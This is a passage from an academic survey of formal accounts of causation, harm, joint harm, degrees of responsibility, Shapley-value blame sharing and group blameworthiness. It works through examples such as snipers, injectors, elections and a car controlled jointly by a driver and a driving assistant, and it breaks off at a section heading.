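The logic described so far doesn't rank a living plant above a dead one. Logicians have mostly added values in order to define obligations. *Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) ranks an agent's choices by dominance, an idea from decision theory. One choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever happens outside the agent's control, and sometimes does better. Watering the plant dominates not watering it, because the agent's watering makes no difference if Ben also waters it, and saves the plant if he doesn't. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) ranks choices by what the agent believes, partly because people who don't know how to fulfill an obligation may deserve an excuse.

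The same ingredients can define harm and benefit, given a utility for the affected person in each history and a default utility d. An agent harms the person by seeing to it that her utility is below d, and benefits her by seeing to it that it is above d. The size of a harm can be the gap between d and the best utility in the agent's choice cell, since the agent guarantees a shortfall of at least that much. For a benefit, it is the gap between d and the worst utility in the cell.

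On history 2, Ann benefits Cora by 1 if the default is 0 and does not benefit her if the default is 1, as in the definition by Beckers and colleagues.

The two definitions also agree about several cases in which one agent's choice fixes the outcome. When the Joker sprays one of Batman's eyes, he sees to it that Batman's utility is 0.5, below a default of 1, so he does a harm of 0.5 and no benefit. In the manufacturer's model, the self-driving car that steers into the fence does no harm. Bob's utility is below 1 whichever of its two options the car takes, so D2 fails. In Bob's model, the car could also have alerted him, which would have left him unhurt, so it does harm him. These verdicts match those for strict harm.

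The case of a person who must choose which of two children will live is an exception. Beckers and colleagues found that her choice strictly harms her when each child's survival has its own variable. Under D2 her choice does not harm her, because a child dies on every history. This is an advantage of the logical definition, since she had no better option.

Its treatment of failures to act is much less attractive. Suppose that Ann promised to water the plant but stayed in bed, Ben did nothing either, and the plant died. The default is 1 and Cora's utility is 0. Under the definition, Ann still does Cora no harm, because Ben might have watered the plant. In a causal model with L = A or B, Ann's failure to water is a but-for cause of the plant's death and a harm of 1. The definition is too narrow for most purposes because it doesn't count breaking such a promise as harm whenever someone else might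 have stepped in.

### When nothing guarantees the result

The problem comes from D1 and affects actions as well as omissions. The operation discussed earlier cures a patient completely unless, with probability p, it kills him. If the result is a matter of chance, the surgeon's choice cell contains some histories in which he recovers and others in which he dies. So even if p is one in a million, she doesn't see to his recovery if he recovers, or to his death if he dies.

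The source of the uncertainty matters. Perhaps the operation kills only patients with a certain allergy, and this patient already has it. All histories through a moment share the same past, so he dies on every history in which the surgeon operates. If he would have lived with the drug, she sees to his death by operating, even if nobody could have known about the allergy. In a structural causal model, the allergy and the chance event would both belong to the context, and the surgeon would get the same verdict in either case.

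Another agent's choice can remove the guarantee, just as chance can. *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot, 2008) describes two agents at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. If one lifts its end and the other does not, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks. The agent that lifted did not guarantee this, since the table would have stayed level if the other had lifted too. The other agent did not guarantee it either, since the first might have kept still. Neither alone saw to it that the vase broke, although together they did. Under the but-for test, both agents caused the break, since the vase would have stayed intact if either had acted differently.

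The obvious remedy is to drop the requirement that the action guarantee the result. *Actions and outcomes* (Huffer, 2007) proposes "act" operators, which credit an agent with a result if it occurs and depended on the agent's taking a particular course of action. The surgeon then gets credit for the cure if it depended on the operation. However, it is difficult to define "depended" using only a set of possible histories.

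Requiring that the result be absent from every history on which the agent chooses otherwise is too strict. The plant lives on history 3, where Ann doesn't water it and Ben does, so Ann would get no credit even on history 2, where Ben does nothing. Requiring only that the result be absent from some history on which she chooses otherwise gives Ann credit for the plant, but can also give her credit for the weather. Suppose she waters the plant and it rains that night. On some other history she doesn't water it and the night is dry, so by this test she brought about the rain.

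Stit logics lack a way to match histories, which a structural causal model provides by holding the context fixed. Streit, in *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, grants that stit logics cannot represent causal reasoning as fully as structural models can, though they allow some reasoning about what an agent could have done instead. He adds probabilities to the logic and shows that one can construct counterexamples to each of the non-probabilistic definitions of responsibility he considers, so we cannot use such counterexamples to choose among the definitions. Sergot (2022), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in Stit*, offers what his subtitle calls a preliminary account, so the search for a weaker operator continued more than thirty years after the first one.

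### A model that lists who is affected

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) keeps the equations and adds a list of what is good or bad for whom. Its aim is to let a program judge whether an action treats someone merely as a means. The models contain actions, background conditions and consequences, each of which is true or false, with an equation for each consequence. They also contain the goals of each action, a set of persons, and a relation K. Each entry in K specifies an action or consequence, a person it affects, and whether the effect is positive or negative.

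Lindner and Bentzen use the ordinary but-for test and call c a direct consequence of y if y is a but-for cause of c. "Direct" is misleading here, because the consequence may be many steps away. In their first example, someone presses a switch, the light goes on, and she can read her book. Being able to read is a direct consequence of pressing the switch, although it depends on the light. By the same definition, if Ann suggests that Ben water the plant and he does, its survival is a direct consequence of her suggestion.

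In their model of the trolley problem, a tram is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where it will kill a sixth. Under the model's equations, persons 1 to 5 survive if the agent pulls the lever, and person 6 survives if the agent does not. In K, surviving affects a person positively and not surviving affects a person negatively. The goals of pulling the lever are the survival of each of persons 1 to 5.

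Suppose the agent pulls. If an intervention undoes this, the first five people die and the sixth lives, so pulling is a but-for cause of all six results. It affects five people positively and one negatively. To judge whether pulling is permissible, Lindner and Bentzen first ask who is treated as an end. This requires that some goal of the action affect the person positively and that none affect her negatively. The first five meet this condition and the sixth does not. Lindner and Bentzen then offer two readings of "treated as a means". On the first, a person is a means if something that affects her also helps to cause a goal. The sixth person's death does not help to cause a goal, since the others would survive even if she did too, so pulling is permissible. On the second reading, anyone affected by a direct consequence is a means. That includes the sixth person, so pulling is forbidden.

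K records only a plus or a minus for each effect, so it does not show whether one effect outweighs another. In a second example, Bob has his leg amputated in order to survive. The amputation affects him negatively and his survival affects him positively, but the model does not combine them into a total. The modeler also assigns the signs directly, without comparing the amputation to a default or an alternative. This makes K closer to the non-comparative view of harm, on which some states are bad in themselves. The causal part, by contrast, has the weakness of the but-for test. Lindner and Bentzen mention someone who shoots a man already dying of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of his death, so by their definitions his death is not a consequence of the shot.

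### Causes in a history of actions

The situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about change, treats actions as basic elements and describes a history as a sequence of actions from an initial state. Its axioms specify when each action is possible and which actions make a given fact true or false. In 2018 Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski used this language to define the causes of an effect that was false at the start of a history and true at the end.

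One method finds the causes of an effect by working backward through the history of actions. It starts with the action that brought about the effect, meaning that the effect was false just before the action and true from then on. This action is a cause. The method then determines what had to be true just before the action for it to be possible and to have this effect, and finds the earlier action that made that condition true. It repeats this step until it reaches the start of the history.

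Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, give the example of a driverless car with a safety system that hackers can corrupt. Turning damages the car if the system is corrupted. The car drives from intersection I to J and turns there. Someone hacks it, and it drives on to K, turns again, and ends up damaged. The search goes as follows:

- The turn at K made it true that the car was damaged. For this, the car had to be at K with a corrupted system.
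- The drive from J to K made that true. For this, the car had to be at J with a corrupted system.
- The hack made that true. For this, the car had to be at J.
- The drive from I to J made that true.

The turn at J is not a cause, because the system was still intact and the turn changed nothing that mattered later.

This search doesn't use counterfactuals. In the original plant story, the history contains a single action, Ann's watering. The soil was dry before it and wet afterwards, so her watering is the cause, whatever Ben would have done. But the effect must be something that was false at first, such as the soil being wet. The plant was alive from the start, so no action achieved its being alive. Crediting Ann with keeping it alive requires the separate notion of a maintenance cause, an action that averts a threat to something already true. The same problem arises for harm. The mother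 who gave Bamm-Bamm a drug to make his symptoms chronic left him no worse than before. If the effect is that his health is below the default, it was already true before she acted, so no action in the history achieved it.

Khan and Soutchanski earlier proved that the causes found by this search are sufficient for the effect but may not be necessary, because if they are removed from the history, a later action may produce the effect instead. The plain but-for test can therefore fail, and two recent papers try different ways of connecting the search with a counterfactual test.

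*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) deals with effects that build up over time. In its example, the problem is to identify what caused the core of a nuclear plant to reach 1,000 degrees. The core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, and the temperature begins to rise by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails at 15 seconds, and the rate rises to 100 degrees a second. Someone measures the radiation at 20 seconds, and someone repairs the pipe at 26, by which time the core is at 1,400 degrees.

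The temperature passed 1,000 at 22 seconds, shortly after the radiation measurement, but measuring radiation does not heat anything. Khan and colleagues instead look for the conditions that were raising the temperature at that moment, which were a ruptured pipe and failed cooling. The cooling failure is the primary cause because it was the action that completed this combination.

Their counterfactual test replaces the primary cause with an action that does nothing, then looks for a primary cause in the changed history. If there is one, it must be an action that the original cause had preempted, so they replace that too, and continue until no primary cause is left. They call the result a "defused" situation. They prove that if none of the conditions that drive the effect held at the start, then in the defused situation either the effect is gone or the history is impossible to carry out. In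 the power plant example, one replacement is enough. Without the cooling failure, the core would have been at 685 degrees when the pipe was repaired.

This theorem gives the definition only limited support. Khan and colleagues point out that it would still hold if the cause were defined as the last action in the history that has any effect. The test shows that the effect disappears once the cause and everything it preempted are removed, but not that the definition identifies the right cause. The definition also identifies only one cause, although the rupture and the cooling failure were both causes by the but-for test. Without the rupture, the core would have been at only 555 degrees after 26 seconds, so the rupture was just as necessary as the cooling failure.

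*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) includes a counterfactual test in its definition of a cause. A cause is the shortest opening stretch of the history that meets two conditions. First, the effect must hold from the end of that stretch onward. Second, the effect must not appear if one removes the stretch and carries out whatever part of the rest is still possible.

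Consider a robot that picks up object C and then object D, where the effect is that it is holding at least one of them. Under Liu and Belle's definition, the cause is both actions together, because removing the first leaves the second, which is enough for the effect. Liu and Belle note that Halpern's modified definition gives the same answer when lightning and a dropped match both start a forest fire and either would have been enough. Batusov and Soutchanski's backward search finds only the first action, because the robot was already holding something after picking up C. Liu and Belle prove that their cause always includes every action that the backward search finds, and it may include more.

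The definition sometimes includes too many actions in the cause. Suppose the robot picks up C, which is fragile, and drops it. It then picks up D, makes it brittle by chilling it, and drops that too. The effect is that C or D is broken. The cause should be picking up and dropping C, but the definition adds picking up D, because if only the actions on C were removed, the remaining actions would still break D. Liu and Belle accept this as a limitation. Their definition has trouble when each competing event takes several actions, which may be interleaved with those of other events.

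### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows whether Ann's action or inaction counts as a cause of what happened. In the first row Ben would have stepped in, and in the others his choice does not depend on hers. The actual-cause column uses Halpern's definition with only the variables A, B and L. The last column uses the backward search, with wet soil in place of the plant's survival.

| What happens | Sees to it | But-for cause | Actual cause | Cause in the history |
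|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann waters and Ben stands by | yes, if Ben could have failed | no | yes | yes |
| Ann waters, and then Ben does too | yes | no | part of a cause | yes |
| Neither waters and the plant dies | no | yes | yes | no |
| Only Ann waters, and the plant survives a disease that might have killed it | no | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, three of the approaches can credit Ann, but for different reasons. In a stit logic, she gets credit because Ben might have let the plant die. Halpern's definition holds Ben's inaction fixed, even though he would have acted if Ann had not. In the situation calculus, the history does not include Ben's readiness to help, so removing Ann's watering leaves a history in which nobody waters. This is the same case that results from holding B at 0 in Halpern's definition.

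The third row matters most for harm. In a causal model, Ann can harm Cora by doing nothing to keep her promise, but doing nothing adds no action to a history. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, accept that doing nothing is never an actual cause, and use a separate notion of strategic responsibility for cases such as a doctor whose absence leads to a patient's death. A definition of harm based on histories alone would need a similar addition to cover harm by inaction.

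In the second row, the last two columns disagree partly because of how the case is modeled. Halpern's definition can also give Ann all the credit if the model includes variables for whose water reached dry soil, like those that showed that the heart attack, not the cannonball, killed Batman. Liu and Belle object that such variables assume the answer, and that it is unclear how many would be needed for longer and overlapping events. A history doesn't need these variables because it puts the events in order. The heart attack comes first and kills Batman, so the cannonball changes nothing. But order can't distinguish the two snipers' bullets, which arrive at the same instant.

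## Outcomes produced by several agents together

In the earlier example of two snipers who hit a man's heart at the same instant, the equation for his death is V = A1 or A2, where A1 and A2 are the two shots. He would have died even if only one sniper had fired, so by the counterfactual comparison neither sniper harmed him, although he would have lived if both had held their fire.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) describe a case with the opposite structure in *Plural harm*. Two people independently inject a man with different substances, which are harmless separately but highly toxic when mixed, and he dies. Here V = A1 and A2. If life has a utility of 1 and death 0, each person harmed him by 1, because he would have lived if either had not injected him. The snipers' individual harms add up to 0 and the injectors' to 2, yet one man died in each case. We therefore can't find the effect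 of a group by adding up the but-for effects of its members.

Votes can have either structure. Suppose 11 people vote and Mr. B needs six votes to win, so O = 1 if X1 + … + X11 ≥ 6. If he wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have changed the result alone, as each injector could. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have. So if his victory is bad for someone, the counterfactual comparison implies that six people harmed her in the close election and nobody did in the landslide.

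### Contributions too small to notice

After the explosion at Chernobyl and the gas leak at Bhopal, many people suffered slight harms that were painless and allegedly imperceptible. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, asks whether one ought to ignore acts that harm large numbers of people in this way. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore them, and discussed this mistake in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*.

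Suppose 1,000 people each release one unit of a pollutant, and T is the total released. If the affected person's utility is 1 − T/1000, each release lowers it by 0.001, whether or not she can feel the difference. The but-for comparison works well here, because the 1,000 harms of 0.001 add up to the whole loss of 1.

Now suppose that the pollutant matters only if it makes her ill, and that she falls ill when T reaches 600. With 1,000 releases, she would have fallen ill whatever any one person did, as in the 11–0 vote. Anyone who thinks that an unnoticeable effect is no effect needs a threshold equation like this one, because the linear equation makes each effect tiny but not zero.

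A default utility can create a threshold even when the equation is linear. Suppose the default is 0.9. After 100 releases the person's utility is 0.9, so nobody has harmed her. After 101 it is 0.899. Under the formula Beckers and colleagues use, each of the 101 people has then harmed her by 0.001, because without his release she would have been at 0.9. These harms add up to 0.101, although she is only 0.001 below the default.

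### Causes with several members

Under Halpern's modified definition, the two snipers' shots are a cause of the man's death only as a pair, and each shot is part of that cause. In the injectors example, each injection is a cause by itself, so the pair fails the minimality condition, AC3, and is not a cause.

If harm requires causation, the two shots together harmed the man but neither sniper did. We can avoid this conclusion by counting any part of a cause as a cause. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Halpern suggests that "cause" and "part of a cause" are synonymous under his definition. Both snipers then count as causes, but so do both injectors, and we lose a distinction that Halpern listed as a possible advantage of the definition.

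*What caused what?* (2017) points out that every set of six voters in the 11–0 election is a cause, because the result would have been 5–6 if those six had voted the other way. There are 462 such sets. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is a cause by itself. *What caused what?* instead proposes treating the six winning votes as a single cause, because each is necessary but only all six together are sufficient.

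The earlier versions of the definition counted each of the 11 voters as a cause, but they had a strange consequence, which Halpern credits Livengood with pointing out. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17–2, only A's voters are causes of the victory. But if a third candidate, C, also runs and gets no votes, B's two voters become causes too, because if eight of A's voters had chosen C, the result would have been 9–2–8, and one B voter could then have created a tie between A and C by switching to C. Under the modified definition, any eight of A's voters together are a cause, and B's voters are not part of any cause.

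Adding variables can turn part of a cause into a whole one. Halpern shows this for a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match start together, and the same method works for the snipers. Let K1 = 1 if only the first bullet kills the man, K2 = 1 if only the second does, and K12 = 1 if both do:

- K1 = A1 and not A2
- K2 = A2 and not A1
- K12 = A1 and A2
- V = K1 or K2 or K12

In the actual case, K1 and K2 are 0. If we hold them at 0 and set A1 to 0, K12 also becomes 0 and the man lives. The first shot is now a cause by itself, and so is the second. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, each sniper then harmed the man, and even strictly harmed him, since he would have been no worse off without that sniper's shot.

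Halpern thinks this is right, because anyone who includes these variables presumably cares how the death came about. But someone could include K2 alone, with V = A1 or K2. The first shot is then a cause, and the second is not part of one. Halpern accepts the corresponding result for the fire when we care only about whether the lightning was a cause, but it is much harder to accept for two people who did exactly the same thing.

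### Groups that harm when no member does

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considered a case in which two people, X and Y, simultaneously shoot and kill him, each with a shot that would have been fatal alone. He held that X and Y together harm him, because he would not have died if both had acted differently, even though neither harms him alone. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling, 2021) sets out this answer and the debate that followed.

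This condition is too weak because it lets us add harmless people to the group. Suppose Fred Astaire is dancing nearby. Parfit would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did nothing to him. Parfit therefore added that the group that does the harm is the smallest one that meets the condition.

Neil Feit restated the idea in 2015 in terms of events, so that it also covers cases like Batman's heart attack and the cannonball. He uses the word "plurality" only to refer to several events at once. Several events can together harm a person although none of them harms her alone, just as several pearls can form a circle although no single pearl does.

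There may be no smallest group, however. Suppose a hundred miners die if two or more people stand on a platform, and three people are standing on it. The miners would have lived if any two of the three had stayed off, so three pairs are tied for smallest. The obvious repair is to require only that the group have no unnecessary members. Carlson and colleagues call the result the minimal plurality account. A group of events harms a person if it meets two conditions:

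- P1: she would have been better off if none of the events had occurred.
- P2: no smaller part of the group meets P1.

This is the but-for test applied to groups, with P2 in the role of AC3. If each event either occurs or does not, and there is nothing else to hold fixed, the groups that pass this test are also causes under Halpern's definition. These groups include the pair of snipers, each pair on the platform, and any six voters in the 11–0 election.

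The repaired account also handles an example that Brian Talbot devised against views like Parfit's. Machine 1 fires a shot that would kill Abel by itself, while machine 2 and a man named Barry fire shots that are fatal only together. The equation for Abel's death is V = M1 or (M2 and B). Machine 1 and Barry form a minimal group, because Abel would have lived if both had held their fire, but not if only one had. Barry therefore belongs to a group that harmed Abel.

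The two injectors are a problem for P2, which implies that they did not harm the man together, since each harmed him individually. Carlson and colleagues think that few cases are clearer examples of people harming someone together. They do not think it helps to reply that each injection did harm, since a mosquito bite and an insult may each harm someone and yet be unrelated. Jedenheim Edling suggests that people who find the result odd are confusing the pair with its two members, each of whom plainly did harm.

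Feit allows larger groups by counting any combination of minimal harmful groups as harmful. The two injectors therefore harm the man together, and all three people on the platform together harm the miners. The bite and the insult also become a joint harm, at least in the simple form of the account. Feit prefers a more complicated form, in which only equally large harms can be combined.

Carlson and colleagues have a stronger objection to both forms. Suppose a man with a headache takes two painkillers. One would have cured the headache without side effects, but two also give him heartburn. Let his utility be 0 with no pills, 1 with one pill and 0.5 with two. He would have been better off taking only one, so each pill harmed him by 0.5, given that he took the other. On Feit's account, the two pills therefore harmed him together. But he would have been worse off with neither, so if we define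 benefit in the same way, they also benefited him together. The objection is that no event or group of events can be both harmful and beneficial overall.

One could add that the person must have been better off if nothing in the group had occurred. The two pills then do no joint harm, but another case is a problem for this amended account. Three people each inject a man with an antidote for a snake bite. One dose would cure him, but two or more kill. He would have died of the bite without any injections, so the account implies that the three injections together did not harm him, although each pair did. Carlson and colleagues find it very implausible to say this while holding that three shooters together harm their victim when any two of their shots would have been enough.

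When one act preempts another, the group that counts as having done the harm can again include harmless members. Suppose X shoots a man dead, and Y then fires at the body. If X had not fired, Y's shot would have killed the man. The minimal plurality account implies that X and Y harmed him together. Jedenheim Edling's own account, designed for acts that depend on each other, can include people even less relevant to the harm. In one example, a killer shoots a man, and someone else later warms the frozen corpse from −30 to −29 degrees. Carlson and colleagues show that, on this account, the two harmed the man together. Halpern's definition can exclude Y by holding fixed the fact that Y's bullet did not kill anyone, as it excluded the cannonball.

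Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects to the whole approach. He imagines a journal that rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection. Both recommend rejecting his paper, and each would have done so whatever the other said. He argues that if they had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. The two recommendations together therefore made no more difference than either did alone.

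Parfit and Petersson make different comparisons. Parfit's result follows from setting both A1 and A2 to 0, which is an ordinary intervention in a causal model. Petersson considers what would have happened if the reviewers had not both rejected. This does not define an intervention, because it does not specify which of the two variables changes, so Petersson chooses the smallest departure from the facts, in which only one reviewer changes her mind. The model shows that Parfit's comparison makes sense, but not that it is the right one for deciding who did harm. Petersson prefers to conclude that nobody did harm, and to look for other reasons to hold the reviewers or the gunmen responsible.

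Parfit later abandoned the idea. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences.

### Degree of responsibility

When an outcome has several causes, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how much to attribute to each. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. The measure is based on the 2001 definition of causation, under which one can suppose, in an election for example, that other people voted differently.

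In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before any one vote was decisive. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an actual 6–5 election, k = 0 and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. After a 1001–0 vote, each voter has degree 1/501. Each sniper has degree 1/2, and each injector has degree 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

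An agent's degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew or intended. The voters' degrees are also not shares of the outcome, since they add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degrees do not behave like probabilities, even though each lies between 0 and 1. They also do not depend on how bad the outcome is, so a vote that leads to someone losing a dollar can have the same degree of responsibility as one that leads to someone's death.

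The degree of responsibility measures how close an act came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern therefore also suggest using it to check how well a system tolerates faults. If every component has a low degree of responsibility for the system working, the system can survive several failures at once.

When an agent is unsure of the facts, Chockler and Halpern average her degree of responsibility over the situations she considered possible before acting, and call the average her degree of blame. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and thinks four situations are equally likely. The bottle may already be broken, in which case her degree of responsibility is 0. Her rock and Billy's may hit together, which gives 1/2. Hers may hit first, or Billy may not throw, and each gives 1. Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

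### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, gives shares that do add up to the whole. For a group S, let g(S) be how much better off the affected person would have been if no member of S had acted, with everyone else acting as they did. Undo the agents' acts one at a time, in some order, and assign each agent the improvement that follows when her act is undone. Her share is the average over all possible orders. With n agents, the share of agent j is:

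Σ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × (g(S) − g(S without j))

The sum runs over all the groups S that include j, and |S| is the number of members in S.

The two snipers' shots can be undone in two orders. If we undo the first sniper's shot first, the man still dies, so the first sniper gets 0. Undoing the second shot as well saves him, so the second sniper gets 1. The other order reverses these numbers, so each sniper's share is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. With the injectors, undoing either injection first saves the man and undoing the other adds nothing, so each share is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. The Shapley value therefore does not distinguish between acts that were each enough and acts that were both needed.

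| | But-for harm by each | Causes under Halpern's definition | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two snipers | 0 | the pair | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two injectors | 1 | each alone | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11–0 vote | 0 | any six voters | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 vote, winning side | 1 | each of the six | 1 | 1/6 |

The shares distinguish between agents who play unequal roles. In Talbot's example, machine 1's share of Abel's death is 2/3, while machine 2 and Barry have 1/6 each. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because for each of them, one change elsewhere would have made their shot decisive.

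For the painkillers, the two pills together raised the man's utility by 0.5, so each gets a benefit of 0.25. This avoids the contradiction in Feit's account, but it assigns each pill a benefit even though the man would have been better off without that pill. A Shapley share describes a fair division of what the group did rather than the difference that one agent made, given how the others acted.

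In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use the Shapley value to divide blame among agents, and give three conditions that a division should meet. The shares should add up to the total, renaming the agents should not change their shares, and an agent who contributes at least as much to every group in one situation as in a second should not get a smaller share in the first. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three. Ferey and Dehez have applied it to lawsuits in which the damage each person does depends on what others did earlier, and found that the results agree well with some past cases.

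Some philosophers would reject the first condition. Cooper compared group responsibility to a stew whose flavor comes from the way the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much of the flavor is due to the carrots. The law also does not always limit a defendant's liability to a share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one defendant, who may then try to recover part of the money from the others.

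### Blameworthiness, alone and in groups

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined a degree of blameworthiness in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Suppose the agent did a and could have done a′. Let δ be the amount by which a′ would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, or 0 if it would not have lowered it. Let c(a) and c(a′) be the costs of the two actions to the agent, and let N be a number larger than any of the costs. The agent's degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is:

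δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value over all the alternatives. If an alternative would have cut the probability of an accident from 0.9 to 0.3 and cost 20 more, with N = 100, the result is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The cost term covers cases like Bob's. Few people would blame Bob for Tom's death, even though his choice determined whether Tom died, because he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

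The probabilities come from the beliefs the agent had or ought to have had, so the measure can be high even when her act had no effect. For good outcomes, the paper instead bases praise on a comparison with a default action, usually doing nothing, and requires that the agent intended the outcome. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob deserves no praise merely because he could have shot Tom.

Groups cause a problem for this definition. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. All of them overfish, and the fish die out. But each fisherman correctly believed that ten others would overfish anyway, so his δ is close to 0 and the definition assigns him almost no blame.

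Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They compare how the members were expected to act with how they might have been expected to act after some attempt at coordination, such as installing sensors or imposing fines. The formula is the same, except that costs now include the cost of coordinating. If no two fishermen share a language, the cost of coordinating is so high that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. Suppose instead that the best option was a system of fines that would have cut the probability of disaster from 1 to 0.1 at a cost of 20, with N = 100. The group's degree of blameworthiness is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The Shapley value divides this among the fishermen, and if they are all alike, each gets 0.0072.

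In a longer example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. One of the five believed that each of the other six members had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that n members could pressure the committee, at a cost of 100 each, to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, and that switching her own vote would cost her 2,000. On these assumptions, the group's degree of blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073. By the conditions on shares, the other six members split the remainder equally, at about 0.053 each.

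Changing one assumption at a time shows what the measure responds to:

| Change in the assumptions | Group | The member herself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Switching her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure raises each chance by only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others start with a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When pressure is less effective, the group becomes less blameworthy, but the individual voter becomes slightly more blameworthy because her own vote matters more when the group can do less. When the others seem less likely to vote yes, she and the group both have more reason to act, and both become more blameworthy.

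The bottom row shows the difference between blame and effect most clearly. Even if she votes for the bill, she has some blame for its failure because she could have pressured the others, though her vote does nothing to defeat it. Each of the five members who voted no has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, whatever they believed, because one other member would have had to switch before their own vote was decisive. None of them has a but-for effect, since the bill would have failed even with one more vote in favor.

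### Ensuring, preventing and contributing

The coordination that Friedenberg and Halpern describe is a group's choice of strategy. Computer scientists often represent such choices with a concurrent game structure, a graph of states of the world in which the actions of all the agents together determine the next state. In this work, a group is responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy to prevent it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects this idea to actual causation with a method for turning a structural causal model into a game.

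Their example is a car that a human driver and a driving assistant control together. Let B = 1 if there is an obstacle, and D = 1 if a detection system signals it. H = 1 if the driver keeps driving, K = 1 if the assistant does, and C = 1 if there is a collision. The driver brakes only if there is an obstacle and he is paying attention. The other equations are:

- D = B
- K = H and not D
- C = K and H and B

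Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted. Then H = 1 and D = 1, so K = 0 and there is no collision. If the detection system had given no signal, or if the assistant had kept driving, the car would have hit the obstacle. The detection system and the assistant are therefore each a cause of the car's safety. The driver is not, because there would also have been no collision if he had braked.

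In the game, the driver and the detection system move first, at the same time, and the assistant moves after them. Each agent's possible actions are the values of its variable. The detection system's strategy of giving no signal leads to a collision if the driver and the assistant follow their equations. Kerkhove and colleagues prove more generally that a group's choices are an actual cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy for avoiding that outcome, provided that the other agents act as the causal model prescribes.

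The proviso matters when one agent is a backup for another. Ann has no strategy that lets the plant die if Ben follows his equation. She has one only if Ben's action is held fixed at what he actually did, which was nothing. Causes and strategies match in such cases only if the game holds fixed whatever Halpern's definition holds fixed.

Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, separates three ways of being responsible. An agent may have ensured the outcome, may have been able to prevent it, or may have contributed to it. To have contributed, she must have made a move that was necessary within some minimal chain of causes that was enough to produce the outcome. Karimian shows that the three can come apart and also defines a combined notion. If we take the other agents' actual choices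 as given when asking what someone could have prevented, the cases above come out as follows:

| | Ensured the outcome | Could have prevented it | Contributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two snipers | yes | no | yes |
| One of two injectors | no | yes | yes |
| A winning voter, 6–5 | no | yes | yes |
| A voter in the 11–0 election | no | no | yes |
| Fred Astaire, dancing nearby | no | no | no |

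If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, neither sniper is responsible. Neither injector is responsible if a person must have ensured the outcome. Only the contribution test includes everyone who took part and leaves out Astaire.

That test also groups acts differently from Halpern's definition. Halpern looks for the smallest set of acts that would have had to change for the outcome to be different, which is both shots for the snipers and either injection for the injectors. Karimian looks for the smallest sets that were enough to produce the outcome. Each shot is then a cause by itself, without extra variables for which bullet killed, and the two injections form a single cause. This matches Carlson and colleagues' view that the injectors harmed the man together. But under this test a voter in the 11–0 election contributes just as fully as one in the 6–5 election,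 so finding how much each voter contributed still requires one of the numerical measures.

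## Suggestions, advice and orders: effects that pass through another agent's choice

The snipers, injectors and voters all acted on the outcome themselves. People also affect outcomes by getting someone else to act, as Ann does when she asks Ben to water Cora's plant. In that model, S = 1 if Ann makes the suggestion, B = S and L = B. Suppose Cora has no claim to a living plant, so her default is 0.

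### What Ben does with the suggestion

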